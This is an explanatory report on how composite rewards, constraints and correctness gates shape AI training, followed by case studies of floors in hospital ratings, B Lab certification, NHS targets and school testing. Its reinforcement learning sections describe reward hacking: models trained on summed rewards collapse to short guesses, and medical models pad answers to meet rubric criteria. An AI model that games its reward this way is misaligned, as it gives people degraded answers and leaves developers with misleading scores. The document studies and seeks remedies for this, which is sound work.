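The starting version may already be below a floor. Suppose the developers also require at least 50 for brevity, which starts at 40. If the loop accepts only versions that meet every floor, it will reject an edit that raises brevity to 48 without lowering any other component, and it may never find a single edit that reaches 50.

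Accepting any edit that reduces the total shortfall is risky. The original version is 10 points short on brevity and the edited version is 4 points short on accuracy, so this rule would accept the edit, and a gain in brevity would once again offset a loss in accuracy. A safer rule accepts an edit only if it raises at least one component that is below its floor, lowers no other component that is below its floor, and pushes no component from above its floor to below it. The composite score is used to judge edits only after every component has reached its floor.

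Meeting the limits can reduce how many tasks agents complete. In one of the six cases that Dong and colleagues tested, the original instructions broke the limits on tool calls and on requests for a human. The final instructions met both limits, but the agents completed 45% of tasks, down from 55%. Dong and colleagues write that the best instructions within the limits always matched or exceeded the original completion rate, but their own table contradicts this.

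Sometimes no version meets all the floors. With an adaptive penalty, the multiplier then keeps rising until it reaches its maximum. Dong and colleagues saw this when they tightened the limit on tool calls until their search no longer found acceptable instructions. A multiplier stuck at its maximum doesn't prove that the floors can't all be met, because the search may have missed a version that meets them. Developers can search longer, improve the underlying system, lower a floor or keep the old version.

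If developers want the loop to choose automatically, they need to rank the floors. The method in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* goes through the components in order of priority. If none of the remaining options reaches a component's threshold, it keeps those that come closest and moves on to the next component. Suppose the developers of the answer-writing system can change only the length of the answers, and want at least 78 for accuracy and 60 for brevity. Under the same proportional assumption as before, the accuracy floor requires at least 333 words and the brevity floor allows at most 300. The loop chooses 333 words if accuracy ranks first, scoring 78 for accuracy and 53 for brevity, and 300 words if brevity ranks first, scoring 77 and 60.

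## What do training experiments show about sums, constraints and gates?

An improvement loop edits a system's instructions or code, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes answers, a program or a judge model gives each one a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Developers who care about several qualities often add up the rewards for each, so the total is a composite score. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

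advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the two have an advantage of 1.73 and the six have −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

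### Why a sum favours the easier reward

*Multi-Reward Hacking* sets out a small mathematical model of training with two yes-or-no rewards. The primary reward is for what developers mainly want, such as a correct answer. The auxiliary reward is for a desirable extra, such as a short one. The AI system can choose between three behaviours:

- The idle behaviour earns nothing.
- The easy behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward as well.
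- The hard behaviour earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

The paper's first theorem covers any symmetric way of combining the rewards in which one success scores higher than none and two score at least as high as one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update leads the system to choose the easy behaviour every time, wherever it started.

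The reason is that the two behaviours do equally well with probability η, when both earn both rewards. The rest of the time, the easy behaviour is certain of one reward and the hard behaviour gets one only with probability ρ. With a plain sum, the easy behaviour's average reward is therefore higher by

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ)

The researchers work through a case with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and assume that the true value of an outcome is 0.9 for primary success plus 0.1 for auxiliary success:

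| Behaviour | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward | Average sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Hard | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The system starts out choosing the hard behaviour 45% of the time, the easy one 5% and the idle one 50%. At first the hard behaviour becomes more common because it scores much higher than idling, and the true value rises. Once idling has nearly disappeared, the easy behaviour takes over because its sum is 0.09 higher than the hard one's. After about 10,000 updates the system chooses the easy behaviour 99% of the time. The true value also rose and then fell in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system, but that system's score left out two of the four things that mattered, while the score here includes everything that matters and only the weights are wrong.

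The easy behaviour has the lower true value only if ρ times the true weight of the primary reward exceeds the true weight of the auxiliary reward. In the example, these values are 0.81 and 0.1. For someone who cared as much about brevity as about correctness, the sum would have led to the right choice.

Giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight is less effective under GRPO than the arithmetic of a weighted sum suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that all eight answers to a difficult question are wrong and two of them are short. The short answers have an advantage of 1.73 whether the weight for brevity is 0.5 or 0.01, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the reward. On questions that the model can't solve yet, a smaller weight therefore doesn't weaken the push towards short answers.

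The researchers calculated how small the auxiliary weight would have to be if no behaviour could earn both rewards. With ρ = 0.3, a system that started out favouring the hard behaviour kept it as long as the auxiliary weight was less than about a fifth of the primary one. A system that started out favouring the easy behaviour never switched, even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary one. Since any real set of questions includes some that the model rarely solves, there may be no weight safe for all of them.

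### A reward for short answers in mathematics

The researchers then trained real models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics problems. It received one reward for a correct final answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). They tested it on 1,498 other problems, with four attempts at each, and measured pass@4, the share of problems it solved at least once.

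| What training rewarded | Pass@4 | Accuracy per attempt | Mean length in tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 0.076 | 0.049 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.503 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.220 | 0.207 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.200 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 0.205 | 9 | 0.205 |
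| Sum with an adaptive constraint | 0.222 | 0.206 | 9 | 0.206 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.581 | 0.438 | 175 | 0.332 |

The measurements have an error of about 0.02, so the two sums, the minimum and the constraint did equally badly. With all four, the model stopped working out its answers and just stated a number. About a fifth of these guesses were right. The model solved hardly more problems with four attempts than with one, which suggests that it usually repeated the same guess.

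Even so, all four models solved more problems than the untrained one. The untrained model's score of 0.076 is probably too low, because its answers averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many must have been cut off. A no-regression floor based on that score would still have accepted a model whose mathematical accuracy had been traded away. The loss appears only in comparison with the model trained on correctness alone, which solved nearly three times as many problems.

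**Why the minimum failed.** The minimum rewards only answers that are both correct and short, so the theorem, which assumes some reward for meeting just one of those goals, doesn't apply. The researchers don't explain why the minimum failed here, but their figures suggest a reason. Only 3 in 1,000 of the untrained model's answers were both correct and short. A group of eight answers therefore has about a 2% chance of containing one that gets any reward, so at first nearly every group gives the model nothing to learn from. Long, correct solutions get no reward either, so the model can't learn to solve problems first and to be brief later. A bare guess is right a fifth of the time, so it gets the reward far more often than the untrained model's attempts at a solution.

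**Why the constraint failed.** The constraint was an adaptive penalty, but it set a floor for brevity and none for correctness. At least half of the answers had to be short. The reward was

correctness + ν × brevity

with ν starting at 0.5. After each batch, ν changed by 0.05 × (0.5 − share of short answers). Once every answer is short, ν falls by 0.025 per batch and reaches zero after twenty. From then on, training rewarded correctness alone, but the model still didn't go back to working out solutions in the rest of its 500 steps. A likely explanation is that a model which always makes the same guess gets the same reward for every answer in a group, so all advantages are zero.

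The constraint was met, but it protected brevity, which was in no danger and stayed far above its floor. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a floor under correctness would have prevented the collapse.

**What the gate did.** With P for correctness and A for brevity, each 1 or 0, the gated reward is

P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. A second theorem shows that, in the mathematical model, this reward leads the system to the hard behaviour from any starting point and for any positive λ, if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

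In the experiment, the gate made answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone and lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. Some loss is expected because a short correct answer still receives twice the reward of a long one, which can push the model toward a short solution where a longer one would be safer. The size of the bonus made little difference. When λ varied from 0.25 to 4 with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 for training on correctness alone.

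A gate requires someone to decide which component comes first. The researchers tested a way to make that choice automatically. They trained the model briefly on each reward alone, measured how far its answers moved from the original model's, and put the gate on the reward that moved them least. They reasoned that the original model almost never writes shortcuts such as bare guesses, so a reward that teaches them should move it further. In every Qwen test the method picked correctness, because the auxiliary rewards moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far. The researchers concede that a small movement doesn't prove that a reward matches the true goal. Developers who already know which component matters most don't need the method.

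### Other rewards and other models

In a second experiment, *Multi-Reward Hacking* gave the auxiliary reward for a negative final answer. This imitates a faulty grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. The sum lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 to 0.041, below the untrained model's score, while the gate reached 0.632. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B scored 0.616 but Qwen3-1.7B scored only 0.040, so weights that work for one model can fail for another in the same family.

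In programming, the researchers rewarded programs for passing all tests and for finishing within 60 milliseconds. Training on the sum of these rewards lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350. A floor at the untrained model's level would have caught this drop. Training with the gate raised pass@4 to 0.595, about the same as training on correctness alone, and the programs ran about a tenth faster.

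Two other results show how a floor on accuracy could miss a collapse. A much larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on the sum with the negative-answer reward, kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 6% of its accuracy. A developer who checked accuracy only halfway through would have seen nothing wrong. Llama-3.2-3B was trained on problems that were very hard for it, and even training on correctness alone reached an accuracy of just 0.201. After training on the sum, its typical answer was only eight tokens long, yet it scored 0.172. A floor 3 points below the correctness-only model's accuracy would have accepted it. When a component's score is low to begin with, a model that guesses may score nearly as well as one that tries to solve the problems.

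The researchers designed all the auxiliary rewards for these tests. A limit of 200 tokens is severe for a model that writes nearly 500, and few developers would deliberately reward negative numbers. The experiments show that summing rewards can ruin the main component even when its reward is accurate, but they don't measure how often this happens with rewards that developers choose in practice.

### A medical rubric

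*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses criteria closer to those used in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using rubrics with about 30 criteria per question. A judge model marked the answers, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. They repeated every training run three times.

They measured the result in two ways on HealthBench, a set of health conversations published by OpenAI. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians agreed on and that training never used. One such criterion is whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. A different judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both.

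| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Groups of criteria in their original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall mark from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
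| Sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Rewritten groups plus that criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the training, with appropriateness measured every 50 steps, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

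The researchers could see the incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item from the rubric without saying anything useful about it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. Developers can run the same check on any composite before optimising it, and it requires only some calls to the judge.

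### Grouping criteria that belong together

The remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the full version, a language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

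If an answer meets the criteria independently of one another, a small increase in the chance of meeting criterion i raises the expected reward at a rate of

(group's share of the total weight) × (product of the chances of meeting the group's other criteria)

Suppose a rubric has 20 equal criteria in four groups of five. Under the sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion by 10 percentage points adds 0.5 points to a reward out of 100. Under grouping, which gives credit for a group only if the model meets all five criteria, the same improvement adds 0.16 points if the model meets each of the other four half the time, but 2.0 points if it meets each of them 95% of the time. The model therefore gains more from completing a nearly finished group than from meeting isolated easy criteria.

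In the test with edited answers, naming an item no longer raised the reward when the criteria were grouped in their original wording. With the rewritten groups, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points, and an unnecessary high-risk test now lowered it by 5.8. Training with the rewritten groups led to higher coverage and appropriateness than training with the sum, but appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model's. The group scores are still added together, so extra material can earn credit in another group. Answers were still more than three times as long as before training.

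The strict all-or-none rule may not be what helped, because a version that gave each rewritten group partial credit did about as well, and so did asking the judge for one overall mark on the original criteria. In all these versions, no single criterion earns a fixed amount on its own. Putting all the criteria into one group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage (33.5), and in about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward. The minimum in the mathematics experiment had the same weakness, more severely. All-or-none rewards help only if the model succeeds often enough for some answers to score higher than others.

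Adding the missing quality to the score also helped. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric: the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. When the criteria were summed, this raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did, and it didn't lower coverage. The researchers don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, but that overlap is an advantage for developers who know what is missing.

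### Was the sum to blame?

The researchers tested several other explanations for the fall in appropriateness.

The answers were long, so verbosity was an obvious possible explanation for the appropriateness score. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1.

GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, scored more strictly but also showed a fall in appropriateness, from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after training on the sum. A judge from the same family as the training judge showed a fall of only 8 points and a rise in coverage of nearly 18. Developers who check a model with a judge from the same family as its training judge may therefore miss much of the damage.

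None of these judges is a physician. On HealthBench's own test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did, scoring 0.62 against 0.65. On complex responses, it scored 0.45 against the average physician's 0.57. This larger gap matters here because the trained models' answers are long.

The researchers also trained the model to imitate example answers from the dataset that supplied the rubrics, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and coverage was about as high as with the rewritten groups. Choosing the best of six by a summed score evidently did much less harm than optimising that score for hundreds of steps. But the model trained on these examples lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while the model trained on rewritten groups lost almost nothing.

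Tripling the weight of critical criteria, removing duplicate and formatting criteria, and penalising unnecessary tests left appropriateness at 25.3. Better weights didn't help as long as points were still awarded separately for each criterion.

The damage also depended on the subject. The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing and scored them on four general criteria, including relevance and lack of repetition. They also showed two judges pairs of answers without any rubric. The last two columns give the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum:

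| Subject | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change, rewritten groups | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

In writing, training on the sum improved the model by every measure, and in dialogue both judges preferred the trained model despite its lower score. In science, the trained model's answers were more complete but full of extra material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The two judges also disagreed about the repaired medical model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model over it in 33% of decided comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 80%.

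These differences arise partly because the criteria reward different things in each field. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it earned about a third as much as adding real content. In science it earned nothing, because the criteria required things like a particular derivation. Grouping the original criteria also helped less in science, where it recovered 2.6 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

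### An engineer's account

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is an engineering account of training runs on one or a few processors, organised around the runs that failed. In one project, Verma trained an agent to answer questions by searching, using a reward with five components. The linear version of the reward collapsed because of reward hacking, in which the agent found ways to earn reward without doing the task well. Verma replaced it with a reward gated on correctness.

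The gate is named after the function SiLU, also called Swish, which is x / (1 + e^(−x)). The function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, and because it is smooth, the gate opens gradually.

Verma reports that training collapsed when the reward was F1 alone, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, but not when the reward had several components. He also reports that without rewards for behaviour, the agent made an excessive number of tool calls. He doesn't conclude that developers should drop the other components.

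When the reward rises during a run while test results fall, he advises looking at each component of the reward, auditing the agent's behaviour and then considering a correctness gate. He also warns about small tests. In one comparison, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when he extended the test to 500. This is one engineer's experience with his own projects, so it mainly confirms that the collapse also occurs outside experiments designed to produce it.

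### Putting components on the same scale

Another approach keeps the sum but rescales each component first, so that none dominates just because its scores vary more. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.217 with this approach and the brevity reward, no better than with a plain sum. Verma lists a related method, GDPO, among the ideas that failed for him.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, had more success. Their reward model compares answers along three dimensions learned from human preferences, which roughly correspond to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. They calculate and rescale a separate advantage for each dimension, then add the three. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this method and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as judge. After a correction for length, the trained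 model won 56.5% of comparisons, against 41.9% for ordinary GRPO with a single learned reward.

The method also monitors how much of the variation between answers comes from each dimension. If one dimension's share grows too far beyond its starting level, the method lowers that dimension's weight, raises the others and restricts how far the model may move from the original. This resembles an adaptive penalty, but it responds to imbalance rather than low quality. If all answers to a question became less accurate by the same amount, the variation between them would not change, so the monitor would not detect the decline.

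Summing rescaled advantages also still lets a gain in one dimension offset losses in others. Umer and colleagues prove that their method gives a lower advantage to an answer that improves one dimension and worsens the rest, provided the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. Any weighted sum would reject the trade under the same condition. Rescaling can make the condition easier to meet, but it doesn't set a minimum for any dimension. A higher win rate doesn't rule out a loss in one quality either, because the judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer.

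### Constraints that held

The mathematics experiment adapted its constraint from *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024), which proposed constrained training as a remedy for over-optimised reward models. The experiment used two yes-or-no rewards and set a floor only on brevity, so it does not test the original method.

The same adaptation did better on two Llama models with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. It kept accuracy above 0.6, compared with 0.766 for training on correctness alone. The gate reached 0.657 on one model and 0.627 on the other, so its advantage was small at most. Both models had solved about half of their problems before training, whereas Qwen3-4B started with an accuracy of 5%, so they may have had enough correct solutions to build on when the brevity reward faded. With the reward for negative answers, however, the constraint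 left both Llama models with accuracies below 0.1.

Constraints have worked better when they limit the harm that developers worry about, as Peng and colleagues' limit on the harm of each answer did. Their limit on average harm failed much as the floor on brevity did, because a limit has no effect once the model meets it.

Developers can also limit how far training moves the model as a whole, commonly with a penalty that grows as its answers diverge from the original model's. The penalty protects qualities that nobody measures, but it also holds back the improvements that training is meant to bring. In the medical experiment, combining the sum with a strong penalty brought appropriateness back up to 49.3 but reduced coverage to 28.4. With a penalty a quarter as strong, appropriateness was 27.9, hardly better than with no penalty.

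The penalty worked better with the rewritten groups. At a quarter of full strength, appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage 30.5, and at full strength they were 53.6 and 28.4. If the developers had required appropriateness to stay within 2 points of the untrained model's 54.1, the model with rewritten groups and the full penalty would have been the only medical model trained with a rubric reward to pass. It kept 1.8 of the 8.4 points of coverage that the model trained on the same groups without a penalty gained.

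## What happened where rating bodies introduced floors?

CMS, the Medicare and Medicaid agency, gives most American hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. In 2026 it limited the ratings of hospitals with poor safety results, because a hospital could score in the lowest quarter for safety and still earn five stars.

### Safety in the hospital star rating

CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a presentation to hospitals, explains how the rating works. CMS takes 52 published measures, normalises them and sorts them into five groups. A hospital's score for a group is the average of its measures there. The summary score is a weighted average of the groups:

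0.22 × mortality + 0.22 × safety + 0.22 × readmission + 0.22 × patient experience + 0.12 × timely and effective care

CMS then compares each hospital with others that report enough data in the same number of groups. A clustering algorithm divides these peers into five bands by summary score, and the top band gets five stars.

Six of the eight safety measures concern infections that patients acquire in hospital. The safety group has a weight of 22%, so a hospital one unit below average on safety can make up for it by being 0.22 / 0.78 = 0.28 units above average on each of the other four groups. A hospital with satisfied patients and few readmissions could therefore reach the top band despite a high infection rate.

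Since 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get at most four stars. From 2027, CMS plans to replace this cap by taking one star from every such hospital that has more than one. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures.

| Stars without the rule | With the 2026 cap | With the 2027 reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
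| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rules treat a would-be five-star hospital the same way, but the reduction affects many more hospitals. According to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*, CMS estimated from 2024 data that the cap would lower 14 of 2,847 ratings and the reduction 459, or 16%. Even under the reduction, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get four stars if its other results are good enough to compensate. The reduction is also the same for a hospital just inside the lowest quarter as for the least safe hospital in the country.

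### The first results

The estimate of the cap's effect was close. In the 2026 ratings, the cap held 15 of 3,203 hospitals at four stars. Another 385 received five stars, so the cap affected just under 4% of the hospitals that would otherwise have received five.

The cap took a star from few hospitals, since a poor safety score already made five stars unlikely. Of the rated hospitals, 2,359 had at least three safety measures. If CMS draws the lowest quarter from this group, that quarter contains about 590 hospitals, and only 2.5% of them would have reached five stars without the cap, compared with 12.5% of all rated hospitals.

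The number of five-star hospitals rose from 291 in 2025 to 385 in the ratings released in May 2026, according to TechTarget's *385 hospitals get top marks in CMS' 2026 Hospital Star Ratings drop* (2026). This doesn't mean the cap improved anything, because CMS had also added measures of mortality and patient experience and rated 312 more hospitals than the year before.

So far, the cap has demonstrably changed only 15 ratings. The results can't show whether it makes hospitals safer, because they use data that CMS had already published in October 2025. CMS (2025) issued the final rule on 21 November, so the care behind these ratings took place before hospitals knew the cap would apply.

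Patients can't tell which 15 hospitals were capped. CMS doesn't mark them on its public website or in the reports it sends to hospitals. A hospital can work out that it was capped by comparing its summary score with the published range for five stars, but patients see only four stars and can't distinguish it from a four-star hospital with excellent safety.

The rule also leaves out 844 rated hospitals, about a quarter of the total, because they have fewer than three safety measures. Most are small or rural, with too few cases for reliable figures. If a hospital has no safety measures, CMS spreads the safety group's 22% weight proportionally over the other groups, which raises the weight of patient experience, for example, to 28%. Up to 100 of the 385 five-star hospitals may be exempt from the cap, because 100 belong to the peer groups in which most hospitals lack the required safety data.

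### A quarter of hospitals always fails

"Lowest quarter" is a relative standard. If every hospital halved its infection rate, the same hospitals would still be in the lowest quarter. A hospital can also drop into the lowest quarter while its own safety improves, if others improve faster.

CMS concedes that the rule could sometimes lower a hospital's rating even though its overall performance had improved. It argues that every hospital should be working to prevent harm, and that the rule affects only those that clearly lag behind national trends. It also points out that none of the safety measures is close to the point where nearly all hospitals do well. Ranking in the lowest quarter on a measure would then be a poor indicator of danger to patients, and CMS drops measures that reach that point from the rating.

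America's Essential Hospitals, an association whose members treat many poor patients, wants CMS to take account of how ill patients are when they arrive. Otherwise, it argues, the rule could penalise hospitals for accepting high-risk cases. This matters more with a relative standard, because a hospital with difficult cases has to outperform hospitals with easier ones rather than meet a fixed level of safety.

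CMS doesn't appear to have changed its plan for 2027. Its fact sheet on the rule it proposed in July 2026, *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), mentions a proposal to emphasise safety in the star rating in its introduction but never describes one. That mention is nearly identical to a sentence in the previous year's fact sheet, so it may be a leftover. Health Policy Alternatives' *Medicare Program* (2026), a 123-page summary of the proposed rule, has no section on star ratings in its table of contents. CMS released the final rule on 4 November 2026, and the key developments listed in National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026) concern payments and surgical coverage. But that article is written for healthcare investors and might not mention a change to the ratings.

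### Bonuses for hospitals with low quality

The same agency had already met this problem in a scheme that pays hospitals according to a composite score. Medicare withholds a small share of its payments to about 3,000 hospitals and redistributes the money according to their total scores. The total score covers several domains of quality as well as efficiency, which CMS measures by how much Medicare spends on a patient around a hospital stay. Efficiency had a weight of 25% in 2017.

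The US Government Accountability Office (2017), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* that some hospitals with below-median quality received bonuses because their efficiency scores were high. These bonuses went against CMS's stated aim of rewarding high-quality care at lower cost.

The auditors also criticised how CMS dealt with missing data. As in the star rating, CMS spread the weight of a missing domain over the others. Suppose a hospital scores 20 on each of three quality domains and 90 on one efficiency domain, all equally weighted. Its total is 37.5. If one quality domain is missing, the total rises to 43.3, even though the hospital's care is the same.

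The Accountability Office recommended changing the formula so that efficiency would no longer have a disproportionate effect, and changing the treatment of missing domains. Medicare already used a gate in its Shared Savings Program, where groups of doctors and hospitals can keep part of the money they save only if they meet a minimum standard of quality. A similar gate would have blocked the bonuses that the auditors criticised. Most bonuses and penalties were small, though, at less than 0.5% of a hospital's relevant Medicare payments.

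### B Lab gives up its total

B Lab, a non-profit that certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct, has gone further than CMS and stopped using a total score. Under its old standards, a company needed at least 80 points on an assessment of its governance, workers, community, environment and customers. It could collect the points in any combination, so generous treatment of staff could make up for a poor environmental record.

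In April 2025, B Lab published standards that set minimum requirements in seven topics:

- purpose and stakeholder governance
- climate action
- human rights
- fair work
- environmental stewardship and circularity
- justice, equity, diversity and inclusion
- government affairs and collective action

To be certified by B Lab, a company has to meet the requirements that apply to it in every topic, and exceeding them in one topic does not make up for failing them in another. B Lab wanted to stop companies from excelling in one area while neglecting others, and to make it clearer to the public what its certificate means.

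Companies had used the old flexibility for good reasons too. A software firm and a coffee importer don't have the same opportunities to do good, and a small firm may lack the staff to document its conduct in seven areas. During consultations on the new standards, companies raised concerns about complexity and requirements that wouldn't suit every business. B Lab varies the requirements by size and industry, and some apply only three or five years after certification. This makes the floors more workable, but two certified companies may have met quite different ones.

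Other critics thought the standards were too weak. Dr. Bronner's, an American soap maker that had scored more than 200 points under the old system, announced in February 2025 that it would give up its certification. It objected to sharing a logo with large multinationals that had a history of environmental and labour problems and no credible certification of their supply chains. Nespresso, Nestlé's coffee company, had qualified in 2022 with about 84 points, despite protests from campaigners over conditions on coffee farms. A floor for human rights addresses this complaint only if it is high enough and B Lab checks the farms as well as the head office.

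A pass-or-fail standard also gives a company less reason to exceed the minimum. Under the old system, a score of 200 distinguished Dr. Bronner's from a company with 81. B Lab relies on the later requirements to keep companies improving. The new rules don't let companies offset a weak area with a strong one, but whether certified companies now treat workers or the environment better is still unknown, since the change is recent and existing members have time to adapt.

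### Key targets in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the English National Health Service (NHS) rated each hospital trust from zero to three stars every year. The rating combined a small set of key targets, most of them about waiting times, with a broader scorecard. The key targets acted as a floor, because a trust that seriously failed them got a low rating however well it did on the scorecard. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked dismissal, and trusts with three stars gained more independence.

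*What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports large recorded improvements. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had been told since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some were still managing only about 40% when star ratings began. Performance rose sharply once the eight-minute standard became a key target.

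Bevan and Hood also found several ways trusts met targets without providing the intended improvement. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could see them within four hours of admission to it. Some ambulance services altered recorded response times that were slightly over eight minutes. Services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

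The most serious harm they describe occurred at the Bristol Eye Hospital. The hospital met a target for first outpatient waiting times by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost some of their vision over two years because of these delays. The recorded waiting times could still have been accurate, because the hospital had shifted appointments from follow-up patients to new ones, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor moves hours from unmeasured work to the deadline.

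Bevan and Hood also warn that organisations well above a threshold may let their performance slip towards it. They complain that the government didn't audit the data well enough for anyone to know how much of the improvement was real, though they don't claim that the improvements were illusory.

Later studies support the targets more strongly. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, compared England with Scotland, which didn't enforce its waiting-time targets in the same way. They concluded that the English policy reduced waiting times for planned treatment, and found no sign that hospitals had diverted activity from less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, found dramatic improvements in waiting times. They also looked for several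 suspected side effects of the four-hour target and found none.

These findings are compatible with what happened in Bristol. A study of a whole country can rule out widespread harm on the outcomes it measures, but 25 cases of lost vision at one hospital would hardly affect national figures on deaths or readmissions. The evidence suggests that the targets cut waiting times substantially and harmed some patients they did not cover, though nobody has a reliable count of how many.

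### Pupils near the pass mark

A floor can also redirect effort within the component it protects. The American No Child Left Behind Act, in force from 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who passed a state test. A school had to reach the required share overall and within particular groups, such as poor pupils and pupils with disabilities, so strong results in one group couldn't make up for weak results in another.

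The number of passes depends on some pupils more than others. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a pupil's result varies around an expected score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and an hour of extra teaching raises the expected score by 2 points:

| Expected score | Chance of passing | Chance after an extra hour | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | about 0 |
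| 50 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.2 |
| 58 | 34.5% | 50.0% | 15.5 |
| 65 | 84.1% | 91.9% | 7.8 |
| 75 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 0.1 |

Each pupil learns the same amount from the hour, so a school rated on its average score would gain equally from teaching any of the five. If only passes count, the school gains most from teaching the pupil at 58 and nothing from teaching the pupil at 40.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether schools in Chicago followed this incentive. They compared pupils who took a state test in 2002, just after the law came in, with pupils who took it in 2001, when less depended on the results. They used each pupil's earlier results to predict how well the pupil would have done without the law. They also examined Chicago's similar 1996 reform.

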